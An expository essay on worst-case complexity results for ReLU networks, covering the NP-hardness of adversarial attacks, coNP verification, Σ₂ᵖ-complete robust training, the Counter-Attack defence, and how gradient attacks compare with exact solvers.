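# Worst-case hardness results for neural networks: how they are read when they favour attackers and when they favour defenders

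## Attacking, verifying and training as computational problems

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Attackers search for them. Defenders try to train networks that have none, or to prove that a particular network has none within some small distance of a particular image. Since about 2017 researchers have also studied these tasks using computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires. They have shown that, for a very common type of network, finding an adversarial example and proving that none exists are both hard in the worst case. Roughly, no efficient method can do either job for every network unless P = NP, which would mean that efficient algorithms exist for a huge family of apparently intractable problems.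 Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

A critic could say that the field reads this result differently for attackers and defenders. The hardness of attacking gets little credit as protection, because ordinary attack software usually does find adversarial examples. For defenders, the same result is treated as an obstacle. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for proving robustness, call it an "intrinsic barrier" to exact verification of networks of common sizes. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, call it "a barrier of the problem class". *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) gives it as the reason researchers turn to looser methods that need less computation. The critic would argue that if experience outweighs the theorem for attackers, it should be allowed to do so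 for defenders too.

The evidence for this charge is mixed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published an early hardness result of this kind in *Reluplex* while building a tool for defenders, and they played the hardness down. They expected poor worst-case performance but wrote that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable". Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, come closer to what the critic describes. They state that their theorems concern the worst case but still offer them as an explanation of why defences so often fail. Other complaints about the defender's difficulties rest on experience rather than a theorem. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) mentions NP-hardness, then separately observes that hard cases often remain out of reach of reasonable computing budgets. It may also be reasonable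 to judge the two sides differently, since an attacker needs only one success while a defender wants a guarantee.

### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

To prove anything about a network, one must first state a property precisely. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can write down in mathematics which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. It is much easier to write down that small changes to a picture leave the classification alone. Let f(x) be the class that the network f assigns to the input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. The inputs within distance ε of x form a ball:

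B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The bars stand for a measure of distance. A common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, takes the largest change to any single number, so on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 a radius of 8 lets every pixel move by up to 8 levels at once. An adversarial example for x is an x′ in B(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

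These definitions are from Marro and Lombardi, who concede that a ball simplifies human perception but consider it adequate when ε is small enough. Local robustness also doesn't require a correct classification. A network that classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, and every nearby picture as a cat too, is locally robust at that picture.

Most attacks follow the gradient. Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives a low score to the correct label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them:

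xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. Take a pixel with brightness 100, a radius of 8 and a step size of 2. Each step moves the pixel up or down by 2 levels, and after four steps in one direction it stops at 92 or 108. The attacker repeats this for some number of steps, often from several random starting points in the ball, and stops when the network's answer changes. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

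PGD is a heuristic attack, so it can miss adversarial examples. The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and following the gradient leads to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one would expect such a search to be intractable. Their experiments convinced them that it was "tractable after all" for gradient methods, because the peaks that PGD reached had very similar heights, but they acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Gokavarapu and colleagues object to inferring robustness this way because the attack checks only a few points in the ball, when robustness is defined over all of them.

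### Three problems and their complexity classes

Attack, verification and robust training differ in how their questions combine the quantifiers "some" and "every". Complexity theorists classify yes/no questions in the same way.

| Problem | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Does some x′ in B(x, ε) have f(x′) ≠ f(x)? | NP |
| Verification | Does every x′ in B(x, ε) have f(x′) = f(x)? | coNP |
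| Robust training | Do some weights θ exist such that every x′ in B(x, ε) has the same class as x? | Σ₂ᵖ |

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given suitable evidence. Attack is in NP because we can check a proposed adversarial example by measuring its distance from x and running the network once. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Marro and Lombardi prove that attack is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which combine linear maps with the function max(0, z).

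For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Local robustness is such a problem, because a single adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness, though no single input can confirm it. Each ReLU in a network is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear map, and finding a suitable input is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that questions of the attack type are in NP, since one can guess the state of each ReLU and then solve one linear program. With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ patterns of states, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues studied. A proof of robustness has to account for all of these patterns, whereas an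 attack needs only one that contains an adversarial example.

Such a proof need not check the patterns one by one. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs were irrelevant to a given question, so their program could discard whole groups of patterns at once. Some networks and inputs have short proofs, but nobody has found a kind of short proof that works for every robust instance. Finding one would show that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

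Strictly, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, and verification, its complement, is coNP-complete, though papers often call verification itself "NP-complete". The distinction doesn't affect running time, because a program that always answers one question correctly also answers the other. Such a program is an exact verifier, called a "complete verifier" in much of the literature. Li and colleagues observe that the strongest possible attack, one that finds an adversarial example whenever there is one, would be an exact verifier. A defender who wants certainty and an attacker who wants never to miss an adversarial example therefore need the same algorithm, and the hardness theorem is an obstacle to both.

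Both sides can use methods that take less computation than an exact solution. The attacker can run PGD, which may miss adversarial examples that exist. The defender can use a relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with looser constraints that are easier to compute with. If the network cannot reach a wrong class under the looser constraints, the real network cannot reach one either, and the defender has a certificate, a proof of local robustness at x. If the looser constraints do allow a wrong class, the result is inconclusive, because they may allow outputs that the real network cannot produce. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verifiers as approaching a network's true robustness from opposite sides, with attacks overestimating it and relaxations underestimating it.

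Robust training asks whether some choice of weights keeps a network's classification unchanged under every allowed perturbation of its input. Even someone who is given the weights must solve a verification problem to check that they are robust. The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions with this "some, then every" form. Marro and Lombardi prove that robust training of a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when the network has to be robust at only one input. By a standard conjecture, Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP, so a trainer who could solve every NP problem instantly would still have no efficient general method for robust training. Marro and Lombardi's formal version also requires the weights to pass a quick admissibility test. Without such a condition or an accuracy requirement, the task is trivial, because a network with all its weights at zero gives every input the same class and is therefore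 perfectly robust.

Practical training aims lower. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a nested optimisation:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x′, y) for x′ in B(x, ε)

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. PGD approximates the maximization, and ordinary training steps approximate the minimization. The resulting network resists PGD, but there is no proof that it resists every attack.

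### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

All three classifications describe the worst case. If attack is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm handles every network, input and radius, provided P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their proofs use whichever networks the argument needs, regardless of how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Gokavarapu and colleagues claim more than NP-hardness supports when they write that, for some families of networks, any exact verifier must take exponential time. An unconditional proof of that would settle the open question of whether P = NP.

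Satisfiability is the standard example of a gap between theory and practice. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and in the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that it is NP-complete. Yet engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check chips and software, and around 2000 the solvers became able to handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables. The usual explanation is that the solvers exploit hidden structure in industrial formulas, though researchers still struggle to say exactly what that structure is. The same solvers do badly on certain random formulas and on formulas from cryptography.

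Katz and colleagues had this example in mind when they expected their verifier to perform reasonably well. Marro and Lombardi draw the opposite lesson from the same field, noting that "some, such that every" formulas are much harder in practice than plain satisfiability. Neither analogy shows whether the networks people train resemble the industrial formulas or the cryptographic ones.

Average-case complexity concerns how hard a problem is on instances drawn from a stated distribution, rather than on every instance. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain why the obvious definition of efficiency in this setting, polynomial expected running time, fails. Suppose an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ and polynomial time on the rest. Its average running time is polynomial, but on a slower machine that squares every running time, the average becomes exponential.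 Levin's definition instead requires longer running times to be correspondingly rarer. For inputs of length n, the probability of needing more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by a fixed power of T. In the sense that matters for security, a problem is hard on average if no efficient algorithm solves more than a small share of the instances drawn.

In his 1995 conference paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo stressed that an NP-complete problem may be easy on almost all instances. He described several possible worlds consistent with current knowledge, including one he named Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for any distribution that an efficient procedure can sample. Training a network is an efficient randomized procedure, so it samples networks from such a distribution. In Heuristica, some efficient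 algorithm would therefore find adversarial examples for typical trained networks wherever they exist and correctly report their absence elsewhere. Every worst-case theorem would remain true but would protect neither attackers nor defenders. Nobody has proved that we do not live in Heuristica, even assuming P ≠ NP.

Cryptography needs hard instances that someone can make together with their solutions. Its basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for a randomly chosen input. Whoever picks the input knows the solution, and everyone else faces a random hard problem. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since no known algorithm on ordinary computers efficiently recovers the primes from their product. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a blog post on the same paper, describes another of his worlds, Pessiland,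 where hard instances are plentiful but cryptography is impossible because nobody can make such an instance together with its solution.

No one has derived one-way functions from P ≠ NP, and Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that some natural proof methods cannot do it. Cryptographers therefore rely on assumptions, which are specific claims of average-case hardness that many people have tried and failed to refute. Such an assumption could protect a defender where NP-hardness cannot, if she can show that anyone who finds adversarial examples for her network could also break the assumption. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether this is possible for any learning task. Such assumptions can also work against her. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* describes a task in which a robust classifier exists but, under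 such an assumption, no efficient learner can find one.

Mądry and colleagues compare their guarantee with cryptography's, where the attacker may use only a polynomial amount of computation. They instead limit the attacker to using gradients of the loss. They wrote that they chose this limit because the complexity of many machine-learning problems is not yet well understood, and because gradient methods solve most optimisation problems in the field.

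## What is proved about ReLU networks

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one usually takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and translates every instance of it into an instance of the new problem. Katz and colleagues started from 3SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability. It asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. If a computer can quickly turn any such formula into a network and a yes/no question about that network with the same answer, then an efficient method for answering questions about networks would also solve 3SAT efficiently, and with it every problem in NP.

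### Turning a formula into a network

Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, and give the network one input per variable. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the clause has the value 1 however many of its literals are true. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals could make up for another clause with none. The last node adds the clause values, and the question is whether some input makes the total equal the number of clauses.

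This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the numbers in between. For example, the formula (a ∨ a ∨ a) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a) requires a to be both true and false, so it has no solution.

| Input a | Value of (a ∨ a ∨ a) | Value of (¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a = 1/2, the three literals in each clause each have the value 1/2 and add up to 3/2, which is enough for the clause to count as satisfied. The total therefore reaches 2, the number of clauses, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The same happens for every input between 1/3 and 2/3.

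Katz and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a component to each input, meant to admit only values very close to 0 or 1. For a tiny number δ it computes ReLU(δ − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + δ), and they required the result to lie between 0 and δ. The component doesn't work. At a = 1/2 both terms are 0, and 0 is an allowed result. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their 2021 paper on the simplest networks, showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement computes

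ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) − 1/2

and requires the result to be exactly 0. The first two terms together give the distance from a to 1/2, so only 0 and 1 pass, and a = 1/2 gives −1/2.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate, without showing that such an input can be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing the ReLU states instead, which leaves a linear program that has a solution of polynomial length if it has any solution. They report that Katz and colleagues repaired the input component in a later version of the article but left this second gap open. The theorem holds despite both flaws, and Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt it.

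### An attack as a special case

The hardness proof by Katz and colleagues allows any linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. An attacker has the narrower problem of finding a point in a ball around one input that the network puts in a different class from that input. Because a special case of a hard problem can be easy, Marro and Lombardi gave a separate hardness proof for attacks.

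The proofs use the input (1/2, …, 1/2) and the ℓ∞ distance with radius 1/2. A number is within 1/2 of 1/2 exactly when it is between 0 and 1, so the ball is the whole cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and its corners are all the possible truth assignments. The ball therefore contains an input with some property exactly when the cube does.

To deal with the values in between, they round inside the network. A coordinate above 1/2 counts as true and any other value counts as false. A ReLU network cannot compute a sudden jump, but a computer stores inputs with limited precision, so there is a smallest gap μ between two different values. The function

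step(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

is 0 when z is at most 0 and 1 when z is at least μ, and no stored value falls between the two. If the inputs are multiples of 1/256, the function climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of 256.

The classifier assigns class 0 to the centre of the cube. It assigns class 1 to any other input whose rounded coordinates satisfy the formula, and class 0 to the rest. An adversarial example for the centre therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula above is unsatisfiable, so every input gets class 0 and the network is locally robust at the centre. If we delete the second clause, a = 1 becomes an adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi extend the result to other distances and to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

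The problem stays hard at small radii, which are more realistic than 1/2 because the ball no longer contains all-black and all-white images. A first layer that magnifies each coordinate's distance from 1/2 turns a small ball into the whole cube, as long as the inputs are precise enough to leave a few values on each side of the centre. The rest of the network is much further from practice than the radius, because it evaluates a logical formula that the prover chose, using steps that are flat almost everywhere.

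The two papers also attach the label "NP-complete" to different things. Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that satisfies given constraints is NP-complete, but in their introduction they applied the label to verification itself, presumably because an engineer verifies a property by searching for a violation. Marro and Lombardi reserve the label for attack and call the complement, deciding that no attack exists, coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also uses "coNP-complete" for what exact verifiers certify.

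The looser usage has nevertheless persisted. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the Reluplex paper with a proof that "robustness verification" is NP-complete, and concludes that an exact verifier must resort to a search that is exponential in the worst case. However, Katz and colleagues proved their theorem for a search rather than for verification, and for general constraints rather than for robustness. The looser wording makes the theorem seem to be about the defender's problem, although an attacker would also have to run the search in the theorem.

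### How far the hardness reaches

One might hope that hardness needs large or elaborate networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it needs very little. One hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they build a network with 2n + m ReLUs whose output is

y = Σ over variables of [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σ over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals)

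and ask whether any input in the cube gives y = n/2. Each variable contributes at most 1/2, and only when it is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts something unless its literals add up to at least 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. For the one-variable formula above, the target is 1/2 and the output never exceeds 1/6, which it reaches at a = 1/3 and a = 2/3.

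The problem is still hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value. Sälzer and Lange offer this result in answer to the objection that the original proof uses an odd collection of weights, and they write that such requirements "are easily met in practical applications". That is true of the values, but the proof encodes the formula in the arrangement of weights across connections, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training is more likely to produce that arrangement. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, since a program can try all their states.

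*Iterated Narrow Networks* similarly proves that verification is coNP-complete for ReLU networks only four units wide. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found verification PSPACE-complete for networks that run in realistic (fixed-point or floating-point) arithmetic, with specifications written in terms of bits. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains both NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

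#### Approximate answers

A defender might settle for a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound r on r₀, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. The ratio r₀/r measures how much robustness the program fails to certify. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program keeps this ratio within 0.99 ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons. Their theorem uses the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. At 10,000 neurons, 0.99 ln n is about 9.1, but the theorem concerns growth with n and sets no limit for a network of one particular size.

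The proof starts from set cover, the problem of picking the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm approximates this minimum within a similar logarithmic factor unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues translate set cover into the search for r₀, so the hardness result also applies to approximating r₀.

The paper uses the theorem to motivate its own fast method of computing certificates, so it presents the theorem as a difficulty for defenders, but it is equally a difficulty for attackers. Suppose an attack always found an adversarial example at most k times as far away as the nearest one, which is at distance r₀. Dividing the distance it found by k would give a radius that is at most r₀ and within a factor k of it. An attacker who wants a guarantee of near-minimal changes therefore needs the algorithm that the theorem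 excludes.

The same paper's measurements are much more encouraging than its theorem. On small networks, the certified radii came within a factor of two to three of the exact distances that Reluplex computed, and the fast method took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers every network and the ℓ1 distance, while the comparison covers a few trained networks and the ℓ∞ distance, the one Reluplex handles.

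P ≠ NP rules out a guaranteed method that runs in polynomial time, but not one that is only slightly slower. Claims of exponential running time need a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under that hypothesis, Weng and colleagues also show that for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm achieves the ratio in time 2^(o(n^c)), meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than n^c.

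#### Random noise in the weights

All these constructions use weights such as 1/2 and 1 that fit together exactly. If hardness depended on that exactness, tiny random changes might make every network easy to verify. Something similar happens in linear programming, where the simplex method takes exponential time on carefully built instances but runs fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains this difference by adding random noise to a worst-case instance.

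In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers a setting where an adversary picks a network, and independent Gaussian noise then shifts every weight and bias before the verifier starts. He proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary could pick, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve efficiently with a small chance of error, and most complexity theorists doubt that it contains NP.

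His proof depends on making the gap between "yes" and "no" large. He gives each clause four ReLUs, arranged so that a true clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output and a false one adds nothing:

(2/3) · Σⱼ ReLU(qⱼ − 1/2) − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3)

With k true literals, the first part gives k/3 and, if k is at least 1, the second subtracts (k − 1)/3. Inputs between 0 and 1 no longer help, because rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output. For example, if every variable is 1/2, each clause contributes −1/6.

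The proof then uses a theorem by Johan Håstad. It is NP-hard to tell whether a formula is satisfiable or no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of its clauses, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, changes the output by an amount that also grows in proportion to m, but the change stays below the margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). In that case, the noisy network's largest output is above the threshold exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

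The result holds for networks with a single hidden layer, and it is evidence against the suggestion that networks are hard only when their weights take exact values. The noise is very small, though, for weights between −1 and 1. By the bounds in the proof, noise only twice as large could be expected to exceed the margin. Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard, or that noise never helps a particular verifier. The adversary still chooses the network, which still encodes a formula after the noise is added.

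### Robust training at a single input

Marro and Lombardi's main theorem is that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even at a single input, which places it one level above the attacker's problem in the polynomial hierarchy. They write in the abstract that this asymmetry "provides a rationale" for how often people fool supposedly robust classifiers.

The proof uses networks chosen without regard to how likely they are. According to the paper, a result about typical cases would need assumptions about the training distribution and would be very difficult to prove. The paper gives two reasons to expect the result to matter in practice anyway. First, quantified formulas, the "some, such that every" kind, are harder in practice than plain satisfiability. Second, it conjectures that neural networks share the features that make these formulas hard, since networks can represent functions as complicated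 as logical formulas and robustness is a claim about every nearby input.

A network that gives every input the same class is robust, so finding robust weights can be hard only if something limits the trainer's choice. An accuracy requirement doesn't make the task hard when only one input matters, because a constant classifier with the right label for that input is both accurate and robust there. The hardness must therefore come from a test v that accepts some weights and rejects others.

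In the appendix, Marro and Lombardi start from a formula with two groups of variables and ask whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. They build a network much like the one for attacks. The input, rounded to 0s and 1s, sets the second group of variables. The adjustable weights set the first group, and v accepts them only if each is exactly 0 or 1. The rest of the network is fixed. The network assigns class 0 to the centre of the cube and class 1 to any other input that makes the formula true. It is therefore robust at the centre exactly when the weights make the formula false for every input.

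Consider the formula (¬p ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬p) ∧ (q ∨ q ∨ q), where p is the adjustable weight and q is the input. Training here means choosing p = 0 or p = 1. If p = 1, the formula is false whatever q is, so the network is robust. If p = 0, an attacker can change the class by setting q = 1. The usual trick of setting all the weights to zero does not work here, because setting p to 0 only makes p false and leaves the fixed part of the network unchanged.

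People who train networks in practice face no such restriction, since they can set any weight to any value the computer can store. The predicate v is general enough to cover realistic requirements. For example, it could check in polynomial time that the network classifies a whole training set accurately. Realistic robust training is therefore a special case of Marro and Lombardi's problem, but the hardness of the general problem doesn't imply that the special case is hard. The proof leaves open whether robust training stays Σ₂ᵖ-hard when v is an accuracy requirement and every weight is free.

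The formal statement also contains a slip. As printed, it requires that some weights exist such that, if they are valid, the network is robust. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so any invalid weights satisfy the condition, such as the value 2 in the proof's construction. Every instance built in the proof would therefore have the answer yes. The proof uses "valid and robust", which is clearly the intended condition, and the theorem holds with that correction.

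For a trainer with realistic computing power, both complexity labels directly imply the same thing, that no efficient method works in every case. The extra level of Σ₂ᵖ matters only to someone who can already solve NP problems. Good satisfiability solvers come close to that on many industrial formulas, so the comparison with quantified formulas is the most relevant part of Marro and Lombardi's case. But that comparison is between kinds of formula, and it applies to networks only if the networks people train resemble those formulas, which Marro and Lombardi present as a conjecture.

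According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, training a ReLU network is complete for the class ∃ℝ even with no adversary involved. This class consists of problems that can be reduced to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers, and it includes every problem in NP. Fitting a network to data is therefore hard in the worst case, yet engineers do it routinely. If worst-case hardness is a poor predictor for ordinary training, it cannot explain much of the difficulty of robust training without additional evidence.

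Marro and Lombardi list other advantages for attackers that have no formal connection to complexity classes. An attacker can query and study the model, can concentrate on one input at a time, and doesn't have to preserve the model's accuracy. Any of these could explain the record of broken defences, so one would expect that record whether or not the theorem describes practice.

### Counter-Attack

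The second half of Marro and Lombardi's argument receives less attention and favours defenders. Their theorem about training covers only defences built into the weights, so they propose a defence called Counter-Attack that acts when the model receives an input. Before answering, the system attacks its own input. If the attack finds a nearby input with a different class, the system flags the original input and passes it to a slower, more reliable model or to a person. Otherwise, it returns the network's ordinary answer.

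Suppose an attacker changes a legitimate input x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, and the network assigns x′ a different class. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′. When the system attacks x′, it therefore has at least one target to find, namely x. If the attack is exact, it always finds something and the system always flags x′. No attack within radius ε gets through. (The theorem as printed makes this claim for radii of at least ε, but the proof covers radii up to ε, and the claim would be false for larger ones.)

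To beat Counter-Attack, an attacker has to go beyond ε. Given a larger radius ε′, the attacker needs an input that the network misclassifies and that is locally robust at radius ε, so that the system's attack on it fails. Whether such an input exists is again a question of the form "some, such that every", and Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They start from the same formula problem as before, but each input coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, now carries two variables. The half of the interval it falls in sets the attacker's variable, and the quarter within that half sets a variable that the defence can vary. The defence's radius is between 1/4 and 1/2, so its search around the attacker's input reaches both quarters but cannot cross into the other half without meeting inputs that reveal the attack. The attacker has to choose halves that make the formula false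 for every choice of quarters. In this construction the attacker's radius is 1/2, less than twice the defence's.

Marro and Lombardi conclude that the asymmetry has flipped, since fooling the defence is now in a harder class than running it. This is correct, but running Counter-Attack with an exact attack is NP-hard, and the system has to do it for every input it receives. They also prove that the complexity of attacking a classifier is at most one level above the complexity of running it. An ordinary ReLU network already has a gap of this size, because running it is easy and attacking it is NP-complete. Counter-Attack moves both tasks up one level, so the gap stays the same.

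An undefended network therefore has the same kind of theoretical advantage as Counter-Attack. Few people would trust an undefended network on that basis, so the theorem about Counter-Attack deserves similar caution.

The defence also doesn't make a network more robust. If the network has an adversarial example near a legitimate input, the system flags the legitimate input too, and it would flag every input to a network with no robustness anywhere. Marro and Lombardi recommend the defence as a complement to robust training. If a heuristic attack replaces the exact one, every flag is still justified, but a missing flag doesn't prove that there is no adversarial example nearby, and the guarantee within ε no longer holds. On small image classifiers, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of heuristic attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by less than 5% on average.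 A method that computes lower bounds on this distance restores the guarantee but flags some inputs unnecessarily.

Marro and Lombardi treat their two Σ₂ᵖ theorems differently. They connect the first, about training, to a long list of broken defences and call it a reasonable explanation of why robust classifiers are hard to build. They warn that because the second theorem concerns the worst case, fooling Counter-Attack should be easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε. The warning is sensible, since a large enough ball may contain ordinary images of other classes that the network classifies robustly. But the first theorem also concerns the worst case, and its training problem is easy when the trainer can choose any weights.

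One could defend the difference on the grounds that the first theorem agrees with experience, whereas there is no comparable record of people trying and failing to fool Counter-Attack. That is a fair reason to be more confident that robust training is hard, but the confidence then comes from the record of failures, and the theorem adds little to it. Someone who thinks the theorem helps explain those failures, because Σ₂ᵖ problems tend to be much harder in practice than NP problems, should also predict from the second theorem that attackers who may go only slightly beyond ε will find Counter-Attack much harder to fool than an ordinary network.

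Experiments on networks small enough for exact attacks could check this. They would set ε′ slightly above ε and compare how often a fixed amount of search fools the bare network with how often it finds a misclassified input that the system fails to flag. If the search easily found such inputs wherever they existed, that would be evidence against using the Σ₂ᵖ label to predict practical difficulty, for trainers as well as attackers.

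## How gradient attacks perform on trained and random networks

Comparing an attack's result with the best possible result can show whether worst-case hardness protects trained networks. Finding the best result requires an exact solver, which only works on small networks, so the evidence about larger ones is indirect. Theoretical results partly explain why the attacks succeed by showing that, on many networks with random weights, a single gradient step on the input usually changes the answer.

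### Many starting points

Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that PGD gets stuck. They took five test images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks they had trained against PGD.

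For any one image and network, the final losses of the attack runs fell in a narrow range with no outliers. Adversarial training made the losses much lower, but they stayed close together. The runs ended in different places, with pairs of end points about as far apart as two random points in the ball and at angles close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. These results are the evidence for the paper's claim that the search is tractable for gradient methods.

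Every run used PGD, so the experiment measures only what PGD can find. If PGD could reach a higher peak from at least 0.003% of the starting points in the ball, 100,000 random starts would have found it with a probability of about 95%. But in high dimensions, a wide region can fill far less of the ball than that. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube half as wide as the ball fills only one part in 2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume. If a higher peak sat in a region of that size, random starts would almost certainly miss the region. PGD might still climb into it from outside, but checking that requires a method that does not rely on gradients.

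### Comparing attacks with exact answers

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex as such a method. They first ran a gradient attack to find an adversarial example, then used Reluplex to check whether one existed closer to the image. They repeated the check in a binary search until they knew the smallest possible distance to within 0.001, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The result is a ground-truth adversarial example, which is provably as close to the image as possible, up to that precision.

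They chose ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into each of the nine wrong digits, which makes 90 experiments for every combination of network and distance measure. The network had three layers of 24 ReLUs and classified 97% of digits correctly. They also tested a copy with adversarial training. The attack came from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who designed it for Euclidean distance, and the team adapted it to the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances. For ℓ∞, the experiments that Reluplex finished gave these averages:

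| Network | Finished experiments | Distance found by the attack | Smallest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. Carlini and colleagues took this as evidence that gradient attacks are about as good as any other attack.

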